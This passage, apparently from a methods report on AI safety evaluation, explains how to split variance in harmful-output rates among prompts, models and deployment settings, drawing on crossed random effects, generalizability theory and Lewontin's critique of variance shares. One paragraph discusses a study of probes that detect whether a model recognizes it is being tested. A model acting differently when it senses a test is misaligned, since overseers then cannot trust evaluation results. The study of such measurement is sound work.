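| Setting only | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Prompt and model | 4 + 1 + 2 | 0.70 |
| Prompt and setting | 4 + 0.5 + 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Model and setting | 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 | 0.20 |
| All three | everything except noise | 0.90 |

Prompts have no single intraclass correlation. Two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 or 0.90, depending on what else they share. Households do have a single one, because two people who live together always share a district as well.

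When a test uses one model in one setting, the correlation between two responses to the same prompt is different again, at 7/8, or 0.88. The total variance then excludes differences between models and between settings. The differences between prompts include every interaction involving prompts, because the test can't show whether another model would have ranked the prompts differently. Correlations from repeated runs of a single agent, such as those Mustahsan and colleagues reported, measure how well one run predicts the next for that agent, not the share of variance that prompts would have across many agents.

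The multilevel approach still works when factors are crossed, even though they no longer form a hierarchy. The components still add up to the total variation, and researchers can still recover them by comparing pairs of responses. In the example, responses that share a prompt and a model have a correlation of 0.70. The prompt and model shares alone would give 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, so the remaining 0.20 is the share of their interaction. *On the use of multilevel modeling as an alternative to items analysis* makes the general point for experiments on language that a single multilevel model can include two random factors crossed at one level.

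### What a nested analysis gets wrong

Software for multilevel models will accept a hierarchy that does not exist. Take a test with 100 prompts, 5 models and 4 settings, with several responses in each of the 2,000 cells, and suppose that an analyst places prompts within models and models within settings. The software then treats prompt 1 on one model and prompt 1 on another as two unrelated prompts. With the components above, the standard calculation for balanced data gives these results on average:

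| Level in the nested analysis | Estimated component | Share | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | 0.3 | 3% | Part of the setting component |
| Model within setting | 1.5 | 15% | Model and model × setting |
| Prompt within model within setting | 7.0 | 72% | Prompt and all three interactions involving prompts |
| Response noise | 1.0 | 10% | Response noise |

An analyst who reads the third row as the effect of prompts will conclude that prompts account for 72% of the variance, when the true prompt component is 40%. The other 32 percentage points are mostly interactions. The difference affects testing, because a developer can find requests that are dangerous on every model by testing any one of them, but if the danger lies in particular pairings of request and model, results for one model are a poor guide to results for another.

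The nested analysis underestimates the setting component because it deducts too much for differences between models. The average scores of the four settings vary by about 0.6. The analysis assumes that each setting had its own five models, so it deducts about 0.3, the variation that chance differences between those groups of models would produce. But the same five models ran in every setting, so most of that variation did not arise. If the models differed more, the estimate could fall below zero, and analysts commonly replace negative estimates with zero.

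Reversing the order, so that settings are nested within models, raises the apparent share of variation due to settings from 3% to 10% and lowers the share due to models from 15% to 9%. The choice between these orders is arbitrary, whereas geography determines that households lie within districts.

The nested analysis also makes the overall mean look too precise. Sampling 100 prompts contributes 4/100, or 0.04, to the variance of the mean, however many models answer them. The nested analysis treats these as 100 × 5 × 4 = 2,000 different prompts, which gives 4/2000, or 0.002. The corresponding standard error is 0.04 points instead of 0.20. Doubling the number of models would halve the mistaken variance even if no prompts were added. The analysis also counts the 5 models as 20.

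For a comparison between two models, the error runs the other way. When both models answer the same prompts, a risky prompt raises both averages, and its main effect cancels in the difference. With 100 prompts in one setting and one response to each, the sampling variance of the difference is

2 × (2 + 0.5 + 1) / 100 = 0.07

where the three terms in brackets are the prompt × model interaction, the three-way interaction and the noise. The nested analysis assumes that the models answered different prompts, so nothing cancels, and it uses 2 × 8/100 = 0.16. The standard error rises from 0.26 to 0.40. Two models that really did answer different prompts would need 229 prompts each to match the precision of 100 shared ones.

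*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) shows the same cancellation in psychology. Differences between participants' average scores add to the standard error of a comparison between two conditions when each participant takes part in only one condition, but not when each takes part in both. *CyclicJudge* (2026) applies the same principle to judges. When the same judges score every response, a consistently harsh judge lowers all the scores by the same amount, so the harshness does not affect comparisons between responses.

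### Single responses and missing cells

Testers can save money by collecting one response per cell, but then they can't separate the three-way interaction from noise. Both terms take a new value in every cell, so with one response per cell the analyst can estimate only their combined variance. In the example, the analyst would find a combined component of 1.5 and could not tell whether it was split into 0.5 and 1, all interaction, or all noise.

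*Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) accepts this limit in a study of automated essay scoring. It crosses 300 people, 2 tasks, 6 encoders (models that turn an essay into numbers) and 4 scoring heads (components that turn those numbers into a grade), with one score in each of the 14,400 cells. The four factors yield 15 main effects and interactions, and the study treats the four-way interaction as inseparable from error.

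The problem also affects yes-or-no labels, even though the rate determines their variance. One test could have a harmful-output rate of 50% in every cell, while in another, half the cells, scattered at random, always give a harmful response and the other half never do. With one response per cell, both tests would produce the same kind of data, in which about half the cells have harmful labels. A second response per cell would distinguish the tests, because the two responses in a cell would always match in the second test.

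However, each repeat must be a new measurement. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had each judge model score every response three times to separate the highest-order interaction from noise. At first, 99.8% of the repeated cells were byte-identical because the service relaying the requests had cached the earlier answers and returned them. This made the noise component appear to be zero. Anand found the fault by checking the response IDs.

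A similar merger happens on a larger scale when the tester never varies a factor. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about tests that use a single judge and one wording of its instructions. The judge's errors become part of the components for responses and for scoring criteria, and no later calculation can separate them. The same happens when testers use one deployment setting. In the example, the prompt × setting component is added to the prompt component, which rises from 4 to 4.5. The model component rises from 1 to 1.5, and the prompt × model component from 2 to 2.5. The main effect of the setting becomes part of the overall mean. A test in one setting can therefore show large effects of prompts and models that are partly effects of the setting on particular prompts and models.

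When whole cells are missing, the shares may not add up to 100%. For example, two equally safe models might each respond harmfully to 20% of risky prompts and 2% of mild ones. If the first model answers 90 risky prompts and 10 mild ones, and the second answers 10 risky and 90 mild, their overall rates are 18.2% and 3.8%. When each factor is analyzed alone, prompt type accounts for all the variance in the underlying rates and the model accounts for 64%. The shares add up to 164% because both analyses count the same differences.

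Fitting both factors together solves this case because each model answered some prompts of each type and the models' rates agree within each type. If the first model had answered only risky prompts and the second only mild ones, no analysis could distinguish the two explanations.

Even correct variance components add up to the variance in real traffic only if the effects are independent. If permissive services attract risky requests, the total also includes twice the covariance between the prompt and setting effects. With variances of 4 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5, this adds 1.4, so the two main effects together produce a variance of 5.9 instead of 4.5. The extra variance belongs to neither factor alone. If risky requests instead go mostly to cautious services, the covariance is negative and the total is smaller than the sum of the components.

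### Clark's argument and crossed random effects

Psychologists encountered the problem of crossed factors long before language models existed. In a typical experiment on language, a group of participants responds to a list of words. Researchers treated the participants as a sample from a larger population and calculated how far the results might vary with other participants, but they did not do the same for the words.

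The psychologist Herbert Clark criticised this practice in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". A factor is *fixed* if the units tested are the only ones of interest, and *random* if they stand for a larger population. An analysis that treats the words as fixed supports conclusions about those words only, but the researchers drew conclusions about language in general.

Prompts raise the same difficulty. Suppose a tester sends eight medical and eight legal prompts to 50 models to find out whether medical requests draw more harmful responses. The tester averages the scores for each kind of prompt on each model and runs a statistical test on the 50 differences. Even if medical and legal requests are equally risky in general, the eight medical prompts may happen to draw more harmful responses than the eight legal ones. With a prompt variance of 4, the averages of the two sets differ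 by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. All 50 models share this difference, so it will tend to look like a consistent effect in the test, and adding another 50 models will make the false finding look more certain.

Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, simulated experiments in which participants responded to words under two conditions, with different words in each condition and no true difference between the conditions. A test that averaged over words should have reported a difference at the 5% level in 5% of 1,000 experiments. It did so in 31.0% of them with 8 participants and 8 words, and in 23.8% with 20 participants and 40 words. Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, had earlier found by simulation that in extreme cases the rate of false findings could be at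 least ten times the intended rate.

Clark combined a test across participants and a test across words into one statistic. Baayen and colleagues recommend instead a single model with *crossed random effects*, one set for participants and one for items, which software estimates together. In the larger simulation, this model gave false findings in 5.5% of experiments and a statistic of Clark's type in 5.2%, so the newer method was no more accurate there. Its advantage is that it can handle more, including variables that describe the items or participants, and data with gaps. When the researchers deleted a random 20% of the observations, the rate of false findings was 5.2%. In real traffic, however, the gaps are systematic, because the kind of request affects which service receives it.

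With only 8 participants and 8 words, the usual test on the crossed model gave false positives 8.8% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Many tests of language models include a similar number of models and fewer deployment settings, so using the right statistical model does not guarantee reliable conclusions from a small sample.

The crossed model also attributes the variance to the correct sources. In another simulation, Baayen and colleagues gave 20 items to 10 participants and set the standard deviations themselves.

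| Standard deviation | Items | Participants | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 40 | 80 | 50 |
| Estimate with crossed effects | 39 | 77 | 50 |
| Estimate that ignores items | – | 77 | 62 |

When the statistical model left out the items, most of their variance became part of the residual noise. A tester who made this mistake with prompts might conclude that an AI model's responses were erratic, when the AI model responded consistently to each prompt and the variation came from differences between prompts.

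Quené and van den Bergh argued in 2004 that items should be nested under participants, because a word that is familiar to a nurse may be strange to a carpenter. Baayen and colleagues reply that nesting assumes a word need have nothing in common across participants. A long, rare word tends to slow everyone down, and in their experience statistical tests almost always show that items need their own effect. For language models, nesting would assume that a request for bomb-making instructions is no more likely to be risky on a second model if it was risky on the first. Quené and van den Bergh are right that the same item affects different participants differently, but this is an interaction, which a crossed model can include if the data contain repeats.

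Adding participants does not compensate for a small sample of stimuli. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants respond to samples of stimuli* shows that, in crossed designs, the probability of detecting a real effect usually approaches a maximum below 100% as the number of participants grows. The sample of stimuli determines this maximum, which may be low.

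### Schools and neighbourhoods

Education researchers face a version of the problem that resembles real traffic more closely than a laboratory experiment does. A pupil attends one school and lives in one neighbourhood. A school takes pupils from several neighbourhoods, and a neighbourhood sends pupils to several schools, so neither unit contains the other. *Cross-classified models* give each its own effect:

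score = overall mean + school effect + neighbourhood effect + pupil remainder

If researchers leave out the neighbourhoods, pupils in a school will appear alike partly because many live near one another, and the school component will include some of the variation between neighbourhoods. Researchers can separate the two effects by including both in the model, which draws on differences between pupils from the same neighbourhood who attend different schools, and between pupils at the same school who come from different neighbourhoods.

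School and neighbourhood effects can be separated only if pupils from some neighbourhoods attend different schools. If all the pupils in each neighbourhood went to a single school, neighbourhoods would be nested in schools, and nobody could tell whether a school did well because of its teaching or because of the areas it served. Only the differences between neighbourhoods that share a school could be clearly attributed to neighbourhoods.

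AI services correspond to schools here, and kinds of request to neighbourhoods. Analysts can compare a medical service with a general assistant using the health questions that people ask both. If there are few of these, the estimates will rest on a small and perhaps unusual part of the traffic, even if the full record contains many millions of requests. Testers can create the missing overlap by sending a sample of each service's requests to the other services.

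Crossed effects can be estimated even in very large datasets. Baayen and colleagues describe a university's records with about 1.7 million observations of 55,000 students and 7,900 instructors, where each student met only a few of the instructors. In 2008, a simple statistical model with random effects for students and instructors took about an hour to fit on a fast server. But crossed effects cannot be estimated one unit at a time. In the British data, once the overall figures are known, a district's effect can be calculated from its own residents, but a prompt's effect depends on how cautious the models that answered it were, which must be estimated from their answers to other prompts. Habermann and colleagues show that this dependence also complicates methods that train a neural network for fast estimation, because the network cannot treat each group separately.

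### Generalizability theory

Educational testing produced the most complete framework for crossed factors, *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. An analyst using it first identifies the *object of measurement*, which is what the scores are meant to compare. In a school examination, this is usually the pupil. The other sources of variation, such as the questions and the examiners, are called *facets*, and the aim is to generalize beyond the particular questions and examiners used.

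An analyst can choose different objects of measurement for the same data. Anand treats the AI system as the object and notes that earlier applications to language models used the test item instead, which assesses annotation quality rather than whether a benchmark can distinguish systems. *The Dice Roll Method* treats the prompt as the object. For a safety tester who wants to rank models, model versions are the object, and prompts and settings are facets. If the tester wants to find the most dangerous requests instead, prompts become the object, and models and settings are facets.

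The *generalizability coefficient*, G, is the share of variance in observed average scores that reflects stable differences between the objects. For models that all answer the same prompts in the same settings, the formula is

G = V(M) / [V(M) + V(PM)/p + V(MS)/s + V(PMS)/(ps) + V(noise)/(psr)]

Here V stands for a variance component, and P, M and S stand for prompt, model and setting. The numbers of prompts and settings are p and s, and r is the number of responses per cell. The interactions with models appear because they can change the ranking, while the main effects of prompts and settings and the interaction between them are left out because they shift every model's average equally. Each component is divided by the number of separate draws of it in the average.

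With the components from the running example, a single response in one cell gives a G of 1/(1 + 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1), or 0.20, for ranking models and 4/(4 + 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1), or 0.50, for ranking prompts. The same responses are therefore more reliable for identifying risky prompts than risky models. With 100 prompts, 4 settings and one response per cell, G for models rises to 0.87. Researchers use the formula this way to compare designs before collecting data.

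Misdescribing the crossing makes G wrong. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined a method for detecting whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers record the model's internal activity on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that look like ordinary use, then score how well the difference in activity separates further examples of the two kinds. Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task texts.

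Treating the 36 pairs as 36 independent draws gives a G of 0.629 for comparing four models. The correct analysis, which treats the pairs as combinations of two crossed sets of six, gives 0.257. The results differ for the same reason that 4/2000 differs from 4/100. If a model reacts unusually to one way of announcing a test, six of the 36 pairs share that reaction, and averaging over the pairs does not remove it.

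The interactions in this study were large enough to reverse its conclusions. Changing the wording for ordinary use, while keeping the test announcement the same, moved the correlation between a model's score and its size from +0.94 to −0.82. The interaction between model and pair of wordings was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and task item, so adding more items would hardly help. The exact coefficients are uncertain because the main analysis included only four models. Noël found the same general pattern in two other model families, but with coefficients of different sizes.

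A factor can thus matter a great deal through its interactions even if its main effect is close to zero. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which treats language models and prompting strategies as facets, argues that its three strategies mattered little because the prompt component and its interactions with the models were both small. Published components do not always allow this check. *The Dice Roll Method* gives a formula with separate terms for prompts and for their interaction with models, but the components it reports come from a simpler statistical model with one random effect for each combination of language model and prompt. That effect merges the prompt component, the model component and their interaction.

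G is suited to ranking models, but many safety decisions depend on an absolute level, such as whether a model's harmful-output rate is below a limit. An unusually mild set of prompts doesn't change a ranking if it lowers every model's measured rate equally, but it can put a dangerous model's measured rate below the limit. The coefficient for such decisions is the *index of dependability*, usually written Φ, which also counts the facets' main effects and their interactions with one another as error. In the running example with 100 prompts and 4 settings, Φ is 0.76, compared with a G of 0.87. About three quarters of the added error comes from the main effect of settings, of which the test has only four, and most of the rest comes from the main effect of prompts.

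## Which population a variance share describes

A crossed analysis can assign the variance to the right factors and still leave readers with the wrong idea of which factor is most important. Suppose a tester reports, correctly, that most of the variance in harmful-output rates lies between prompts. A developer might conclude that prompts matter most, and spend the safety budget on filtering requests rather than retraining the model. That conclusion relies on three further premises:

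1. Prompts would also have the largest share in a test with other prompts, models or settings.
2. A factor's share measures how much it contributes to harm, and so how much changing it would help.
3. The tested prompts and models are a sample of the ones the developer cares about, and the sample is large enough to estimate how much they vary.

Each premise can be false even if the tester has made no mistake in the calculation.

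### Shares depend on what the tester includes

In a hypothetical test, five models respond to 100 everyday prompts in one setting. The log-odds of a harmful response are the sum of a prompt effect and a model effect, with no interaction. The prompt effects and the model effects each have a variance of 1, so prompts and models each account for half of the variance in log-odds, leaving aside chance in the responses.

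The tester now adds 100 blatantly harmful prompts. These vary among themselves as much as the everyday prompts do, but their log-odds are 4 higher on average, which would turn a harmful-output rate of 1% into 36%. Each group's average is now 2 away from the overall average, which adds 2² = 4 to the prompt variance. The prompt share rises from 50% to 83%, although every model responds to every prompt as before. Adding only ten blatant prompts would raise the share to 70%. These increases would be the same if the models were especially good at refusing blatant requests, so that the log-odds were 4 lower instead of 4 higher.

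The choice of models affects the variance shares in the same way. If the effects of the five models are −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1, adding a weakly safeguarded sixth model with an effect of 5 raises the model variance from 1 to about 5.

| Test | Prompt variance | Model variance | Prompt share | Model share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 everyday prompts, five models | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| The same, plus 100 blatant prompts | 5 | 1 | 83% | 17% |
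| The same as the first, plus one weak model | 1 | 5 | 17% | 83% |

All three tests could be sensible. A company that buys only from large providers has no reason to include the weak model, but a regulator worried about freely downloadable models has a reason to. The two could publish opposite findings on whether prompts or models account for more of the variation, even if they agree on how every model behaves.

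Shares also change as people fix problems. Freese (2006) points out that medical advances can reduce the part of the variation in health that comes directly from biological differences and increase the part that comes from traits and circumstances that help people benefit from treatment. Similarly, if developers deal with the requests that are dangerous on every model, the prompt share will fall and the other shares will rise, even though nothing else has become more dangerous.

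### Lewontin's argument about causes

Geneticists have argued for decades about whether variance shares reveal causes. The *heritability* of a trait is the share of its variance that genetic differences account for in a particular population. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) argues that a trait can have a heritability of 100% and still change completely after a simple change in the environment. Otherwise, nobody could treat inherited disorders of metabolism. He therefore rejects arguments like the one some people made that, because IQ scores are highly heritable, spending more on education would do little to raise them.

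Lewontin begins with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting the bricks each man laid measures his contribution. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would be absurd, because the wall needs both. Genes and environments combine in the second way, so no one can say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes. Researchers therefore ask instead how much of the variation in people's heights around the average goes with genetic differences. According to Lewontin, they then treat the answer as if it settled the original question.

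Models and deployment settings can combine like mortar and bricks too. Suppose two models have these harmful-output rates:

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 5% |
| Model B | 5% | 25% |

The extra 20 percentage points occur only when Model B has tools, so neither the model nor the tools alone cause them. The shares still divide the variance between the model and the tools, in proportions that depend on how often people use the tools. The next table gives the variance of the underlying rates in squared percentage points, assuming that each model handles half of the traffic.

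| Traffic with tools | Total variance | Model share | Setting share | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 5% | 47% | 47% |
| 50% | 75 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 99 | 82% | 9% | 9% |

The model share rises from 5% to 82% while all four rates stay the same. This is what Lewontin means by calling the analysis of variance "local". A model's main effect is its average over the settings, so it depends on how common each setting is.

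Lewontin also warns that removing a source of variation can increase the total. If half the traffic uses tools, the variance is 75. If every user switches to tools, the setting no longer varies, but the variance rises to 100 because all of Model B's traffic now has the higher rate. If every user stops using tools instead, the variance falls to zero. The shares alone can't show whether removing a source of variation will raise or lower the total.

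Lewontin recommends predicting the effect of a change from the *norm of reaction*, which lists the outcome for each genotype in each environment. The table of four rates above is the equivalent for models. The shares can replace such a table only if the effects are additive, meaning that the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment. Lewontin doubts that this is common, and cites an experiment in which many genetic types of fruit-fly larvae changed rank as the temperature changed. Northcott extends the critique, arguing that the analysis of variance is a poor measure of causal strength in general.

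### The case for a causal reading

Defenders of heritability reply that a local result can still be causal. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, argues that a minimal causal claim requires only that a difference in one factor makes a difference to another in a specific context. Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, argues that it would be irrational to deny that sugar causes diabetes just because nobody has studied sugar under every possible condition. Bourrat (2019), in *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, adds that if dependence on the population ruled out causal claims, it would rule out most causal claims in many other sciences.

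Egeland also argues that researchers must determine empirically how well a share carries over to other populations. For example, researchers have found high heritability values for general intelligence in countries with very different cultures.

These replies refute the strongest version of Lewontin's claim, that the analysis of variance has no use at all. A causal interpretation is even safer in a laboratory test of language models than in genetics, because the tester decides which prompts go to which models. If rates of harmful output differ between prompts by more than chance would explain, the prompts caused the difference, at least for those models.

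But the replies don't justify the claim that prompts matter most. Egeland argues only that heritability can provide causally relevant information, and accepts that large interactions can obscure that information. Oftedal accepts local causal claims but holds that extending them to other environments requires additivity, since environments that look alike may differ in ways that matter.

A variance share also doesn't measure the effect of remedies that the test did not vary. In an earlier example, safety training cut the mean harmful-output rate from 6.8% to 0.23%. A test of that one model before the training would have attributed none of the variance to models, even though changing the model reduced the rate by 97%.

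Shares are more useful as a guide to where to look. Zaslavsky's *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"* (2005) describes surveys of more than 700,000 members of American health plans. Leaving aside differences between individuals, most of the variance in ratings of the plans lay between plans, while ratings of doctors varied mainly by area. The researchers concluded that efforts to improve medical care might have to target the doctors and hospitals in an area rather than the worst plans. They based this on both the shares and their knowledge that plans run their own customer service, while many doctors work for several plans.

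Human geneticists can rarely measure a norm of reaction for a complex trait, because they can't raise the same person in several environments. AI testers can run the same model version in every setting, so they can publish the rate of harmful outputs for each combination of model and setting and show directly whether the effects are additive.

### Fixed effects, random effects and exchangeability

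The earlier definition of fixed and random factors depends on whether the tested units stand for a larger population. Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, finds four other definitions in use, several of them incompatible. One calls a factor fixed if the sample includes the whole population. Another calls it fixed if the software estimates each effect separately, and random if the software pulls the estimates towards their common average, a technique called *shrinkage*. If a company can buy only six models and all six are tested, the model factor is fixed by the first of these two definitions, but random by the second if the analyst uses shrinkage.

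Gelman avoids the terms "fixed" and "random" and asks whether a conclusion concerns the existing units or new ones. The *finite-population variance* describes how much the tested units differ from one another. The *superpopulation variance* describes the distribution they are assumed to come from, and so how much new units would differ. Gelman imagines five medical treatments that turn out to belong to a larger family. This discovery doesn't change the estimates for those five, but it makes the superpopulation variance useful, because someone may now want to predict the effect of a sixth.

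The usual model assumes that the units are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their labels would not change what the analyst expects before seeing any results. This may be reasonable for prompts that one team wrote to the same instructions. It is harder to defend for a handful of commercial models. Testers choose these because they are popular or easy to access, and may include two versions of one product. They are not a random sample of all models, and it is unclear which models that would include. Future models are even harder to include, because developers train them partly to correct the failures of current ones.

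Related models also provide less information than the same number of unrelated models. Suppose a test includes two models from each of three developers, and the effects of two models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.8. The six models then estimate an average only as precisely as 3.3 unrelated models would. The variance among their effects will also be 16% lower, on average, than among six unrelated models. An analyst can add a developer effect to the statistical model, but the estimate of how much developers vary will be based on only three developers.

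An analyst can treat the six models as fixed and describe only them. But Zaslavsky points out that people who care about a specific set of units usually want to compare or rank them, and rarely need their variance. For example, a company choosing among six models needs the harmful-output rate of each one. Gelman agrees in the *Rejoinder to "Analysis of variance"* (2005) that variance components should accompany estimates for individual units, not replace them.

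### How little five or six models reveal about a variance

Gelman illustrates how the finite-population and superpopulation variances differ with a factor that has only two units and a large amount of data on each. The two units' effects are then known almost exactly, and so is the finite-population variance. But the superpopulation variance has to be estimated from the single difference between them, which could be unusually large or small.

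The same calculation works for any number of models. Suppose their effects are independent draws from a normal distribution, and the tester knows each effect exactly. If J is the number of models, s² the variance of their effects and σ² the superpopulation variance, then (J − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. This gives a 95% interval for σ². In every row of the table below, s² is 1. The last column assumes that all the other components are known and add up to 9, as in the crossed example in the previous section, so the estimated model share is always 10%.

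| Models tested | 95% interval for the model variance | Resulting interval for the model share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 to 1,018 | 2% to 99% |
| 5 | 0.36 to 8.3 | 4% to 48% |
| 6 | 0.39 to 6.0 | 4% to 40% |
| 30 | 0.63 to 1.8 | 7% to 17% |
| 100 | 0.77 to 1.35 | 8% to 13% |

With six models, an estimated share of 10% is compatible with models accounting for almost none of the variance or for 40% of it. More prompts or responses would not narrow these intervals, which are already calculated as if each model were known perfectly. Having few models also helps to explain why *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which tests only a handful, reports an interval of 0.000 to 0.879 for the generalizability coefficient.

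Researchers disagree about how many units are needed to estimate a variance. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, list minimums of five to eight in ecology, 10 to 20 in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology. With fewer than five, the variance may be estimated as zero (*A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology*). A reported model share of 0% may therefore mean only that the test included too few models.

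Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, found in simulations that having few groups did little harm to estimates of quantities other than the variance between groups, such as the effect of a treatment applied within each group. Oberpriller and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for groups that differ only in their baseline. These findings are reassuring for a tester who uses six models to measure the average effect of a new system prompt, provided that the effect is similar on every model. They don't help with a variance share, because the poorly estimated variance is then the result itself.

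### Accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy on similar questions

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues applied the distinction between existing and new units to AI benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the American standards institute NIST released as AI 800-3 in February 2026. They define *benchmark accuracy* as performance on a fixed set of questions and *generalized accuracy* as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

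They evaluated 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions; BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, a test of knowledge in several languages. They compared simple averages with *generalized linear mixed models*, a family that includes the logistic random-intercept model described earlier.

The estimated accuracies were similar, but their uncertainty depended on whether the target was benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, this formula makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide. It counts differences between questions as uncertainty, although the questions are fixed. The formula is valid for generalized accuracy, but running each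 question several times narrows the interval, and the mixed model narrows it further. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The mixed model's extra precision depends on additional assumptions, including one about how question difficulty is distributed. Analysts can check some of these assumptions. On GPQA-Diamond, for instance, the chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, so a set of "similar" questions with less chemistry would give higher scores.

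Keller and colleagues also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables and the other about logical fallacies. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions. The second difference largely follows from the first, because the average fixes the total variance of yes-or-no scores.

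The same distinction applies to harmful-output rates. In the example from the section on yes-or-no outcomes, the mean rate is 6.8%. If a tester collects 20 responses to each of 100 prompts and observes that rate, the 95% interval is about 5.9% to 7.8% for those 100 prompts and about 4.2% to 9.4% for all prompts of the same kind. If the limit is 8%, the tester could state that the model passes on these 100 prompts, but not that it would pass on other prompts of the same kind.

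Neither interval covers prompts of a different kind. If researchers wrote the 100 prompts to test chemical weapons safeguards, the population of similar prompts doesn't include ordinary medical questions or next year's jailbreaks. Generalized accuracy also extends a result only to new questions, not to new models. In the crossed example, prompts account for 40% of the variance and models for 10%. But in a test of 100 prompts and five models, the choice of prompts adds only 4/100 = 0.04 to the variance of the overall mean, while the choice of models adds 1/5 = 0.20. Models are therefore the larger source of uncertainty in a claim about models in general, even though they account for a smaller share of the variance.

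### What to report with a variance share

Readers need four pieces of information to interpret a variance share. The first is the population it describes: which prompts, model versions and settings the tester included, how they were chosen, how much weight each received, and whether the share applies only to those units or also to others like them. The second is the scale (log-odds or probability), and the third is the unit of analysis (single responses or rates averaged over several). The fourth is an uncertainty interval that reflects the number of prompts, model versions and settings rather than the total number of responses.

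A full report of the first test in this section would state that models accounted for 50% of the variance in the log-odds of a harmful response, excluding chance in individual responses. It would also state that this share describes five named models and 100 everyday prompts in one setting, with each model and each prompt weighted equally. If the five models stand for a wider population, the 95% interval for the share runs from 26% to 89%, even if the prompt variance is known exactly. The test therefore can't show whether prompts or models vary more.

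## Prompts and model versions: the measured shares

In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) sent 901 socially sensitive prompts to eleven language models from seven developers and measured how harmful the responses were. They report that prompts explain 25.8% of the variance and models 13.9%, which leaves 60.3% unexplained. These figures need a correction before they can be used to judge whether prompts or models matter more, and another result in the same paper appears to contradict them.

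### Eleven models and 901 prompts

SHARP measures the severity of harm in each response, not the rate of harmful outputs. Three judge models assessed each response, and the researchers turned the assessments into ratings between 0 and 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The severity score is the sum of −log(1 − rating) over the four ratings. A response rated 0.2 on all four gets a score of 0.9, while a response rated 0.9 on one and 0 on the others gets 2.3. The score therefore gives extra weight to severe failures, and a few very bad responses can produce much of the variance. The score ignores usefulness, so a model that refused every request would do well.

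The reported percentages are shares of the sum of squares, which are not quite the same as shares of variance. Each prompt's average is based on eleven responses, so the variance of these averages still includes one eleventh of the unexplained variance. The usual correction divides each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom (the number of independent differences it contains) to get a mean square, then subtracts the part due to unexplained variance. Abhishek and colleagues do not publish corrected figures. The table below is a new calculation from their shares, with the scores scaled so that their overall variance is 1.

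| Source | Share of sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Variance component | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 25.8% | 900 | 2.84 | (2.84 − 0.66)/11 = 0.20 | 20% |
| Model | 13.9% | 10 | 137.7 | (137.7 − 0.66)/901 = 0.15 | 15% |
| Remainder | 60.3% | 9,000 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 65% |

The correction narrows the gap between the prompt and model shares from 12 percentage points to about 5. The remaining variation combines the prompt × model interaction with chance variation in the responses. The two cannot be separated with only one response per prompt-model pair.

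Other figures in the paper fit this calculation. The eleven average scores and their uncertainty intervals imply that models account for 13.8% of the sum of squares, almost exactly the reported share. A rank-based test implies that the model rankings on two randomly chosen prompts have an average correlation of only 0.18. The components in the table predict a similar value, 0.15/(0.15 + 0.66), or about 0.19.

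Eleven models give only a rough estimate of how much models vary. By the chi-squared method from the previous section, the 95% interval for the model share runs from about 8% to 35%, so models in general could easily vary more than these prompts do. The estimate also depends heavily on Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B, which had average scores of 2.0 and 2.2, while no other model exceeded 1.3. Without them, the model share of the sum of squares would fall from 13.9% to about 9%.

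Variation across prompts also differs greatly between the models, which a single prompt component doesn't show. The published intervals imply that the standard deviation of scores across prompts was about 0.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.4 for Llama 3.1 405B. Scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safer model, therefore vary much less between prompts than the pooled figure suggests.

### The estimate of zero prompt variance

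As a check, Abhishek and colleagues fitted a second statistical model with a random effect for each prompt. The estimated prompt variance was approximately zero. They suggest that separate fixed effects capture the prompts' influence better than random effects do.

This explanation does not work, because both statistical models give each prompt one shift that applies to all eleven language models. With complete data like these, the random-effects estimate should be zero only if the mean square for prompts is no larger than that for the remainder. In the table above, the prompt mean square is 4.3 times as large.

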